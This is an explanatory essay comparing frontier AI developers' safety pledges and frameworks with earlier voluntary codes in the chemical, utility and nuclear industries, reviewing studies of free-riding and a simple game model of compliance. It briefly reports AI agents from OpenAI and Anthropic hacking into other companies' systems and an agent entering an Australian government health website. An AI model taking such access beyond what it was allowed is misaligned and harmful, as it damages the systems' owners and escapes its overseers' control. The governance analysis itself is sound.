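# How AI safety pledges differ from earlier voluntary industry codes, and what the differences mean for adherence

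## Which pledges and which earlier codes are being compared?

A voluntary code is a set of rules that firms in an industry agree to follow although no law requires it. Chemical makers, electric utilities and nuclear plant operators have joined such codes, often after an accident or under the threat of regulation. Since 2023, companies that build artificial intelligence have similarly made pledges, or public promises about safety, sometimes jointly and sometimes in their own policies. The pledges that matter most come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

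The earlier codes have a mixed record at best. Researchers often found that members behaved no better than outsiders, or that firms that joined late did little more than sign. Whether to expect more of the AI pledges depends on how closely they resemble the earlier codes in what they contain, who wrote them, who can change them, and what happens to a company that breaks them.

### The AI pledges

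On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to a list of commitments. The law firm Jones Day, in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), counted eight and described them as non-binding. The companies promised to:

- test their models for dangerous uses, with their own staff and with outsiders (red-teaming, in the industry's term)
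- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make a model what it is, against theft
- let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- do research on societal risks such as bias and the loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

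Some of these promises commit the companies to less than they appear to. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) points out that the companies promised to test their models but did not explain how the results would affect release decisions. They also promised to release model weights "only when intended", but did not say how they would form that intention. The promise to mark AI-made content apparently does not cover text.

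The scope is narrow too. In the July document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. Read literally, this means a signatory could release a model exactly as good as its best rival's without having to red-team it under the pledge. Eight more companies signed that September. ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Commit to White House's Responsible AI Development Efforts* lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the company's own best one. Presumably nobody expected Adobe or Salesforce to build the most powerful model in the world, in which case the July wording would have bound them to very little. Apple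 became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, and its pledge is the additional commitment in the title of the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The White House published the commitments, as OpenAI acknowledges where it reproduces them in *Moving AI governance forward*, so no company can amend them alone. Any company can stop following them, and the text sets no penalty for doing so. The signatories intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

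The second joint pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. The group was more international than the White House one and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. It also promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The text is the same for every company, but each sets its own thresholds and so decides how strict its promise is. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks. Nobody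 is assigned to check whether the companies keep their promises, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them.

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first well-known one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The details vary, but all three work in broadly the same way. The developer picks a danger, such as a model giving a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk, and tests new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must have stronger safeguards ready, such as filters on what the model will answer or tighter security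 around its weights. Some frameworks have also contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. No framework sets a fine for breaking it. The developer writes the framework, its own staff do most of the checking, and it can rewrite the document whenever its leadership agrees.

The newest joint pledge is a single page. On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times, in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, named the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company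 agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problem.
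3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives the reports.

The first draft came from industry. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to Zuckerberg, and Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, combined her account with a second one from Politico. According to the unnamed sources behind both accounts, Zuckerberg discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the signing lunch but did not sign. Both their companies had signed in 2023 and in Seoul, so only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were original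 signatories of all three joint pledges.

As signed, the accord had no penalties and no timetable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also left the audit without a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill these gaps, but lawyers at Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. On legislation, they noted, the signatories said only that turning the four steps into law may make sense "over time". The companies do commit themselves "regardless of whether this is required of companies", in a passage quoted by The Western Journal in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord is therefore more than a stopgap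 until regulation arrives, unlike the 2023 commitments.

The accord has since gained dates. In October Trump set up a task force on AI, with the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it had adopted its charter by mid-October. Its members met the six companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*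 (2026) added that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December. It called the deadlines firm, but that is hard to reconcile with the White House's "will aim to" wording for the board committees.

The original six companies attended the meeting, with SpaceX in place of xAI, and neither news report names an auditor. By early December the accord had deadlines but still no penalty for missing them. The deadlines matter a little, because an outsider can now see whether a company has hired an auditor on time.

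### The earlier codes

Responsible Care is the code of the American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical makers. The council's board made adoption a condition of membership in 1989, five years after a chemical release at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. As Nash recounts in *Industry Codes of Practice*, members promised to adopt management practices in areas such as pollution prevention, chemical transport and relations with neighbouring communities, but did not promise any particular result. In distribution, for example, each member had to take measures "appropriate to the risk level" and decided for itself what was appropriate.

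Checks on compliance came late and stayed mostly inside the industry. At first there was no deadline, and only a consultant, who combined the results for the whole membership, knew how any single company was doing. From 1994 a member could opt for a visit by a verification team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether the company had, for example, a documented plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan was any good. In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of companies that had fallen behind to one of its own committees. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, though the association says it has expelled nobody.

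The Climate Challenge programme grew out of the Clinton administration's 1993 climate plan. The US Department of Energy and the electric utilities' trade associations agreed on its outline, and utilities then signed individual agreements to limit their greenhouse gases by 2000. Each utility could choose to commit to a cut in total emissions, lower emissions per unit of electricity, or simply a set of projects. Utilities reported their own progress to the department, and no inspector verified the figures. A utility that missed its target paid no penalty.

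The nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and every company that ran a commercial reactor in the United States joined. Members promised to work towards the institute's standards for running a plant safely and to open their plants to its inspection teams, which included staff from other utilities. INPO's is the only one of the three earlier codes with regular on-site inspections and real consequences for a bad result, including pressure from other chief executives and higher insurance premiums.

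| Code | Members | Author | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7, later 16 | White House, with the companies | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | British and South Korean governments, with the companies | None | None |
| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | One company each | The company | Mostly the company | None in the text |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | Zuckerberg, with Huang and officials | Auditor that each company hires; board committee | None |
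| Responsible Care, 1989 | 191 (in 2000) | Trade association | Consultant; optional verification from 1994 | Pressure from the association; no expulsions |
| Climate Challenge, 1990s | Several hundred utilities | Department of Energy and trade associations | The utility itself | None |
| INPO, 1979 | All US nuclear operators | The industry | INPO's inspection teams | Peer pressure; insurance costs |

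As written, the 2026 accord is stricter than Responsible Care was in its first decade. The chemical makers went seven years without a deadline, while the AI companies went about two months. The accord also requires the auditor to judge whether the controls work, which the chemical industry's verification teams did not do. But each AI company picks its own auditor, and there is no equivalent of INPO, a standing body with its own inspectors and standards.

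### Terms for keeping and breaking a code

Adherence is the degree to which a firm does what it promised. A developer that promised outside testing before every release, but arranged it for only three releases out of four, has partly adhered. Decay is a decline over time in adherence or in the code's requirements. The developer's adherence has decayed if, two years later, it arranges outside testing for only one release in four. Rewriting the promise to cover only "major" releases is also decay, because the code then requires less.

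Free-riding means benefiting from a code's good name without bearing the cost of following it. Nash explains why the chemical industry was prone to it: the public judged the industry as a whole, so a company could leave the spending on cleaner plants to other members and still share the better reputation. Adverse selection is the tendency of worse performers to join a code because they gain most from its good name. A utility with old coal plants, for example, gains more from a government climate programme's approval than one that runs on hydropower.

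Symbolic adoption means joining a code or publishing a policy without changing conduct, as when a developer publishes a safety framework but keeps releasing models on the same schedule with the same tests. This is often free-riding, but a firm can also sign in good faith and then neglect to act on it.

A sanction is a penalty that other people impose on a member for breaking the code, such as expulsion, publicity or a fine. The American Chemistry Council tried a mild one in June 2000, when its board decided to rank members from 1 to 191 on parts of their performance and send the ranking to all of them. The texts of the AI pledges include no sanctions, but breaking a pledge may still have serious consequences. According to a reader's comment on the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, the company could look hypocritical to regulators and its own employees, and could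 face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading its shareholders. The comment doesn't prove that these consequences would be large, and they all depend on somebody noticing the breach and caring enough to act.

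## What did studies of earlier voluntary codes find?

Studies with fairly good data have often found that members of voluntary codes do no better than outsiders. People often confuse this finding with two separate claims, that worse firms are the ones that join and that members' commitment fades over time. A code could attract the worst firms in an industry and still improve them, or it could attract good firms that gradually lose interest.

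Most of the evidence comes from Responsible Care and Climate Challenge. Both are convenient to study because the US government collected pollution figures from members and non-members.

### Do worse firms join?

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, with the rest of the industry. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants report their toxic chemical emissions each year. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 (two years before the code began) to 1996.

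The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They would have learned little from a total in pounds, since the register includes both phosgene, a war gas, and food colouring. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers an emergency response under federal law, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

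Firms that emitted more than expected and firms in dirtier lines of business were more likely to be members in 1990, as adverse selection predicts. But membership was also more common among large firms, firms that concentrated on chemicals, and firms whose names or brands a group of MBA students recognised. A company like Du Pont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it could gain from the code even if smaller members did nothing. So the membership probably included both firms that wanted cover for their emissions and firms that wanted the code to work.

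Members may also have been less dirty than they looked. King and Lenox point out that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than outsiders did. And because size was measured by number of employees, a plant that made more chemicals with fewer workers would have looked dirtier for its size than it was.

Climate Challenge attracted a different mix of companies. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities, of which 62 joined at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. The early joiners had already spent more on air pollution controls than the late joiners or those that never joined. The Department of Energy had suggested that cuts made under the programme might count as credits if Congress later regulated emissions, so a utility that had already started cutting emissions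 had good reason to have its efforts recorded.

The late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than even the utilities that stayed out. Adverse selection therefore seems to have begun after the launch, when staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit, put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A utility could avoid such criticism by signing, without changing its power plants.

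### Do members improve more than outsiders?

A code that attracts polluters could still be worth having if it made them improve. King and Lenox describe three ways this might happen without penalties. Managers of lagging firms might feel embarrassed in front of their peers, new values might spread through the membership, and firms might learn from one another how to cut pollution cheaply. The chemical association held thousands of meetings and forums a year, which gave members many chances to influence and learn from one another.

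The study found no sign that the code worked. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members of similar size, visibility and starting emissions, by 0.045 a year on the study's emissions score. That gap is small compared with the differences between firms (standard deviation 0.8), but too large to attribute to chance.

The comparison could mislead if members differed from outsiders in some way that the data missed, so King and Lenox ran a second analysis that compared each firm with itself, inside and outside the code. The gap was no longer statistically significant, but this is weak evidence in favor of Responsible Care, because the estimate depends only on firms that joined or left during the period. There were few of them, as membership grew from 130 to 160. The estimated gap widened to 0.070, but the margin of error nearly tripled. The safest conclusion is that the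 code did not speed up its members' improvement, and it is unclear whether the code slowed it down.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a cleverer way around the selection problem. A chemical company joins Responsible Care with all its plants at once, but each plant has its own pollution level. In one of their examples, local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join, because it must pay for some of the required improvements anyway. If it joins, its Louisiana plant also comes under the code, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers compared many such plants with similar plants outside the code, so they could get closer to the effect of membership. Economists call the pressure in New Jersey an instrumental variable. For firms with a single plant, the researchers used other predictors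 of joining, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

Their final estimates cover 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the code, and raised pollution relative to plant size by 15.1%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the 15.9% increase offset roughly four years of cuts. An earlier working paper with a smaller sample found increases of 7–9% in some analyses and no clear difference in others. The size of the effect evidently depends on the data and the method, but neither paper found that the average member plant became cleaner.

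The method assumes that what happens in New Jersey does not directly affect pollution in Louisiana. Membership would look better than it was if Dow's engineers took what they had learned from one plant to the other, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest processes to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, but such tests cannot rule out every connection of this kind.

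Climate Challenge did no better overall, as participants cut their emissions no more than outsiders did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out, given its size, politics and past spending. They then used those probabilities to explain its carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Early joiners cut their emissions significantly more than outsiders. The estimate for late joiners suggested higher emissions but was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The sample included only 21 late joiners, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement among them.

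The size of the early joiners' cut is hard to believe. The paper describes it as a relative decrease of 14.1%, but illustrates it with a utility whose emissions rate falls from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, a drop of about 70%. Dividing that drop by five years gives 14.1%, so the published figure is probably a yearly average. It seems unlikely that a typical utility cut its emissions rate by 70% because it joined a programme without penalties. The finding that early joiners did more is more trustworthy than the estimated size of the difference.

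These researchers measured pollution rather than adherence, so their results do not show that members broke their promises. Responsible Care required its members to work on "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how large the reduction should be. A member could therefore improve more slowly than its competitors and still keep its promise. A utility in Climate Challenge could promise to absorb greenhouse gases rather than emit less, and absorbing them would not lower its emissions per megawatt-hour. Some of the disappointing results may therefore come from firms that kept weak promises.

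Comparing members with outsiders has another weakness, because a code may change the outsiders too. King and Lenox found that after 1990 non-members sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, while members improved at much the same pace as before. They suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution mostly at companies outside the program. This explanation is speculative, because comparing the years before and after 1990 cannot separate the code's effect from that of other changes. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period.

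Still, free-riding explains the evidence on members quite well. A polluting firm that joined looked much like every other member, and after an accident it could cite the code as evidence that it had taken care. This protection reduced the pressure on it to improve. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

To explain why the firms that made an effort tolerated those that didn't, Delmas and Montes-Sancho draw on Michael Lenox's 2006 suggestion that a code may need free-riders to survive. A programme that includes nearly the whole industry looks like an alternative to regulation, even if half its members do nothing. If the active members left in protest, they would draw attention to the free-riding, and they were already the firms under the most political pressure.

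### Does commitment weaken over time?

Decay is the least studied of the three claims. The closest evidence is the contrast between early and late joiners in Climate Challenge, but that compares different firms rather than the same firms over time. As far as anyone can tell, the late joiners never started keeping their promises. Average adherence to a code can therefore fall as new members join, even if every founder keeps its promise.

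The remedy depends on whether newcomers or founding members are the problem. If it is newcomers, a code can make its entry requirements stricter. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest separate membership tiers for firms with different levels of performance, as in the LEED rating system for green buildings. Stricter entry requirements would not stop a founding member from losing interest later.

Even the problem with newcomers may not occur in every code. King and Lenox found little difference between firms that joined Responsible Care after 1990 and those that were already members. Dirty firms did not rush to join, and clean firms did not leave to avoid being associated with them. Joining or leaving did not noticeably change a firm's performance. There was also no early burst of effort that could later fade, since members improved no faster after the code began than they had before.

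Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed plants for 14 years, which should be long enough to see adherence decay, but their main result is an average over the whole period. Their working paper reports no improvement in various time periods either, which is some evidence against the idea that the code worked at first and then stopped working. Measuring decay properly would require checking every year how much of its original promise each firm was keeping. The closest thing in the chemical industry was an annual self-assessment that each member's chief executive had to sign, which was not an independent measure.

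### What did the industry gain?

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King offered an explanation for why the industry kept Responsible Care going and spent millions of dollars advertising it, even if it did not make its members cleaner. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other firms with chemical operations departed from their expected level over the next five days. The sample contained 735 firms.

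Before Bhopal, a typical accident took about 0.3% off the share prices of other firms in the same line of business. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, apparently because investors had come to see any accident as bad news for all of these firms. After the launch, the loss was negligible. Barnett and King checked whether investors had just forgotten Bhopal, but the time since the disaster did not explain the change.

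The benefit depended on whether the firm that had the accident belonged to Responsible Care. When a member had one, other firms lost less than they would have before the code, and this was equally true of members and non-members. Barnett and King think this was because members gave thousands of plant tours and kept local officials informed, which made an accident less of a shock. They cite a city manager who was less afraid of an Exxon plant in his city after visiting it, though he still did not expect the industry to be safe all the time.

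This helps to explain how a code can satisfy its members but disappoint everyone else. The chemical firms wanted to protect a shared reputation, and a firm can improve its reputation without reducing its emissions. A code may also give firms less reason to press each other to be careful, if one firm's accident no longer harms the others. Barnett and King did not test this possibility.

Since 2002, Responsible Care has required members to have an independent third party certify that they follow the code. Critics had wanted this reform for years, and it could plausibly help, because a firm that does nothing finds it harder to hide that from an outside inspector than in a questionnaire it fills in itself. None of these studies can show whether it did help, because King and Lenox's data end in 1996, Barnett and King's in 2000, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001. Their results are evidence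 about a code without certification, and it would be wrong to cite them against a code that has it.

Certification would not solve every problem. Barnett and King explain that membership tells the public which firms are better only if there is a credible auditor, membership is too burdensome to be worthwhile for poor performers, good performers want to join, and customers or campaigners can reward or punish individual firms. An auditor also cannot make up for weak rules.

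### When does a finding carry over to another industry?

King and Lenox warned that although they had studied thousands of plants, these made up a single case. To apply their result to AI, we need to identify the mechanism that produced it, work out which conditions that mechanism needs, and check whether the AI industry meets them. A difference between the two industries matters only if it alters the mechanism. For example, chemical firms sell solvents and AI developers sell access to models, but that alone doesn't make either more likely to keep a promise.

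King and Lenox attribute free-riding in the chemical industry to the absence of sanctions. Outsiders could not easily see what a particular member was doing, and the association did not punish anybody. Their explanation also requires that a firm can ignore the code without facing consequences from elsewhere. The nuclear operators' institute, for instance, was a private body, but a government regulator behind it could shut a plant down. The AI pledges contain no sanctions either, so whether the explanation applies to them depends on what, if anything, outside the pledges serves as a sanction.

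King and Lenox suggest that a regulator, an independent certifier, or the press and campaign groups could enforce a voluntary code in any industry. They argue that the enforcer must be an "informed outsider". An insider may go easy on a colleague or use the rules against a rival, and antitrust law restricts what a trade association can do to its own members. The outsider must also be able to investigate individual firms, because otherwise it has no evidence to act on.

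In AI, it is harder to find someone who is both independent of the developers and well informed about them. Journalists are independent and write about the companies constantly, but they depend on what a company publishes or somebody leaks. The external auditors required by the 2026 White House accord should see far more, but each company picks its own auditor, and the reports go to the company's board. If the findings stay with the board, the public will know little more about AI companies than people living near chemical plants knew about the chemical industry in 1995. If the findings become public, and a bad report drives customers away or brings in a regulator, AI companies will face a sanction that the chemical industry lacked, and King and Lenox's result would be a poor guide to what they will do.

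Similarly, Delmas and Montes-Sancho did not find that joining Climate Challenge late itself caused inaction. The utilities that joined late operated in states with less political pressure for environmental laws, sold less electricity in their local markets, had weaker ties to the trade association and had done less to cut pollution beforehand. An AI developer that signs a pledge a year after the others may be under just as much scrutiny as they are, in which case we can infer little from the date about whether it means to keep the pledge.

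Researchers did not pick these codes at random, which is also a reason for caution. Nearly all the evidence here is American and environmental. Barnett and King mention similarly disappointing results from other industry programmes, but those were also for environmental improvement. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report more than 300 voluntary environmental agreements in the European Union, against around 200 in the United States, and European governments often negotiate them with a whole industry. In 1995, for example, German industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% in ten years, and in return the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax. A code backed by such an explicit bargain might work differently from Responsible Care.

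The methods also work best in industries with many members and many outsiders, because researchers need to compare the two groups. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly every firm in a concentrated industry tends to join a code at about the same time, which makes the code's effect difficult to isolate. The best-studied codes therefore come from industries with plenty of both groups, where free-riders can also hide most easily. Codes in small industries may work better or worse, but that would be hard to tell from this kind of study.

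Researchers also need something they can measure. King and Lenox remark that their study would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have to report as much as American chemical makers do. Even with those reports, they measured only part of the Responsible Care code. They used routine emissions, partly because accidents are too rare to show much about how well a firm is doing. The code also covered process safety and emergency preparation, the parts that most resemble a promise to prevent an AI catastrophe.

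## Does it help that there are only a few, highly visible AI developers?

A small chemical firm could join Responsible Care, ignore its code and expect hardly anyone outside the trade to notice, partly because the industry had so many firms. Frontier AI has far fewer developers. Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that its governance could focus on the 5–10 biggest companies, because training the largest models takes huge, visible data centres and chips that very few manufacturers can make.

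Having only a few developers could raise adherence in several ways. Each developer knows who its rivals are and can try out their models on the day of release. Each also has a larger effect on the industry's safety record. If one chemical firm in 150 skimps on safety, that record barely changes, but one frontier developer in five cannot assume that its own effort makes no difference. The press also follows these companies by name, and their incidents can get attention that few chemical spills receive. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) recounts that when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, the prime minister himself announced it.

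### A simple model of keeping a pledge

A repeated game makes the argument more precise. Suppose that n firms have signed a pledge, and that keeping it produces a joint benefit worth V, such as public trust or freedom from stricter regulation, in every round (perhaps a month or a product cycle). The firms share this equally, so each gets V/n. A firm that shirks (secretly stops keeping the pledge) takes all of V in each round until the others catch it, k rounds later. The pledge then collapses, and no firm gets anything from it again.

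Firms care less about later rounds than about the present one. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on the next round. With a δ of 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now. Managers have a low δ if they are impatient or doubt that the game will last.

A firm that always keeps the pledge gets

V/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (V/n) / (1 − δ)

A firm that shirks gets V for k rounds and then nothing:

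V × (1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1)) = V × (1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ)

Keeping the pledge pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and dividing by V leaves 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^k, which rearranges to

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Firms (n) | Rounds until detection (k) | Lowest δ at which keeping the pledge pays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.98 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.993 |

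Five firms can keep cooperating even if their managers are fairly impatient, whereas 150 firms need managers who value the future almost as much as the present. Slow detection can cancel this advantage. Five firms that take 33 rounds to catch a shirker need about as much patience as 150 firms that catch one immediately.

The comparison also overstates the advantage of small groups. The number of firms, n, appears in the formula only because the shirker is assumed to take everything, which is five times the honest share in a group of five and 150 times in a group of 150. A chemical company that skimped on pollution controls saved the cost of the controls, but it could not have captured its whole industry's good name. If shirking instead multiplies a firm's payoff by a fixed number g, the same steps give δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/g, which doesn't depend on n. A firm that earns 50% more by shirking (g = 1.5)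 and is caught after one round needs a δ of only 0.33 to keep complying, whether the group has five firms or 150. In this version, having few firms helps only if it makes shirkers easier to catch or punish.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

Rivals can test a developer's released model, but they can't easily see whether the developer ran the tests it promised before release, or what it did about the results. The Australian break-in happened in June 2026, and the prime minister disclosed it in late September. If a round is a month, that delay makes k about 3, and five firms need a δ of 0.93 rather than 0.80. A breach that harms no outsider could stay hidden for much longer.

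The developers have some ways of watching one another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds safety research, and its members announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public. Sharing is voluntary, so members can presumably withhold embarrassing information. Felstead expects more from direct dealings between two companies, such as the 2025 pilot in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models.

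Elon Musk proposed something similar for the whole industry in September 2026. He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). This could shorten k a lot, because a competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to report them. But a competitor has an equally strong motive to exaggerate faults, so King and Lenox's warning about insiders who use the rules against a rival applies here.

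Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development 'Limits'* describes a proposal made in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He suggested that developers agree on limits to their models' capability and not cross them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One measure would be perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text on average (lower is better). A shared number is easier to compare than a promise to be careful, but outsiders would still have to trust a company's own figure for an unreleased model unless someone independent could check it.

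What happens after a company is caught matters just as much as how soon. In the model the shirker loses everything. A real developer that skipped its safeguards might keep the customers it won, along with a better model to help build the next one. Suppose it keeps a fraction w of V in every later round. The condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (1 − 1/n) / (1 − w)

With five firms and detection after one round, the required patience, δ, rises from 0.80 to 0.89 if a caught shirker keeps a tenth of the prize. If it keeps a fifth or more, no amount of patience is enough, because it does at least as well as a firm that keeps the pledge.

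People inside the companies often talk as if the prize were of this kind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported on a petition whose signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among others, said that competition prevents any one developer from slowing down alone. In November 2026 some Anthropic employees asked whether their company should stop training better models even without a guarantee that its rivals would follow. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, rejected the idea, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is convenient for a company to believe that it can't stop unless everyone does, but this may also be true.

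Competitive pressure is a less plausible excuse for breaking less demanding promises. A company can hire an auditor or publish a safety framework without losing its place in the race, so it has little temptation to shirk. A commitment to pause development might set it back by months. The same five companies could easily keep the first kind of promise and break the second.

The punishment in the model is also a strange one for AI, because when the others catch a shirker, they stop keeping the pledge themselves. If AI companies respond to a rival's missing safeguards by dropping their own, they make an accident more likely, and they may suffer from it as much as the rival does. The threat is not very credible because carrying it out would hurt them too. A sanction that falls only on the company that broke the pledge would be better.

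### What about developers outside the pledge?

Belfield thought that training costs would keep start-ups and open-source groups from reaching the frontier, but said his case would be much weaker if, for example, better algorithms reduced the need for computing power. Few companies have reached the frontier, but others are close behind. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that leading American closed models were just over four months ahead of their open-weight competitors (models whose weights anyone can download), many of which come from China. Mozilla has long championed open-source software and may prefer to find a small gap. Even if the true gap is twice as large, a competitor would overtake the American companies if they paused for a year.

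Outsiders also weaken a pledge before they catch up. Suppose they take half of the joint benefit from five firms that hold back, but would take nothing from a firm that shirked. If shirking is detected after one round, the required δ rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Firms that promise to test models before release would usually lose much less to outsiders, since a few weeks of testing uses up little of a four-month lead.

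One remedy is to make membership necessary for doing business. Belfield suggested that governments let a developer amass large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. That could bring in outsiders that a pledge among American companies would not reach, but the pledge would then depend on government control of chips and would hardly be voluntary.

### Can so few companies legally cooperate?

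Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree with one another, and such agreements look worse when a few firms dominate the market. If the four or five leading AI developers agreed to delay their next models, they would be restricting output as a cartel does, whereas an agreement among 150 chemical firms on how to label drums would barely affect customers' choice of supplier.

Felstead lists output restrictions, market allocation and the sharing of commercially sensitive information among the possible legal problems when companies cooperate. US antitrust agencies issued guidelines in 2000 accepting that competitors sometimes need to collaborate, but withdrew them in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from working together.

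In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and that this could look like an attempt to keep competitors out. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt the sharing of threat information. That exemption might help developers warn each other about an attack, but it would probably not protect an agreement to pause.

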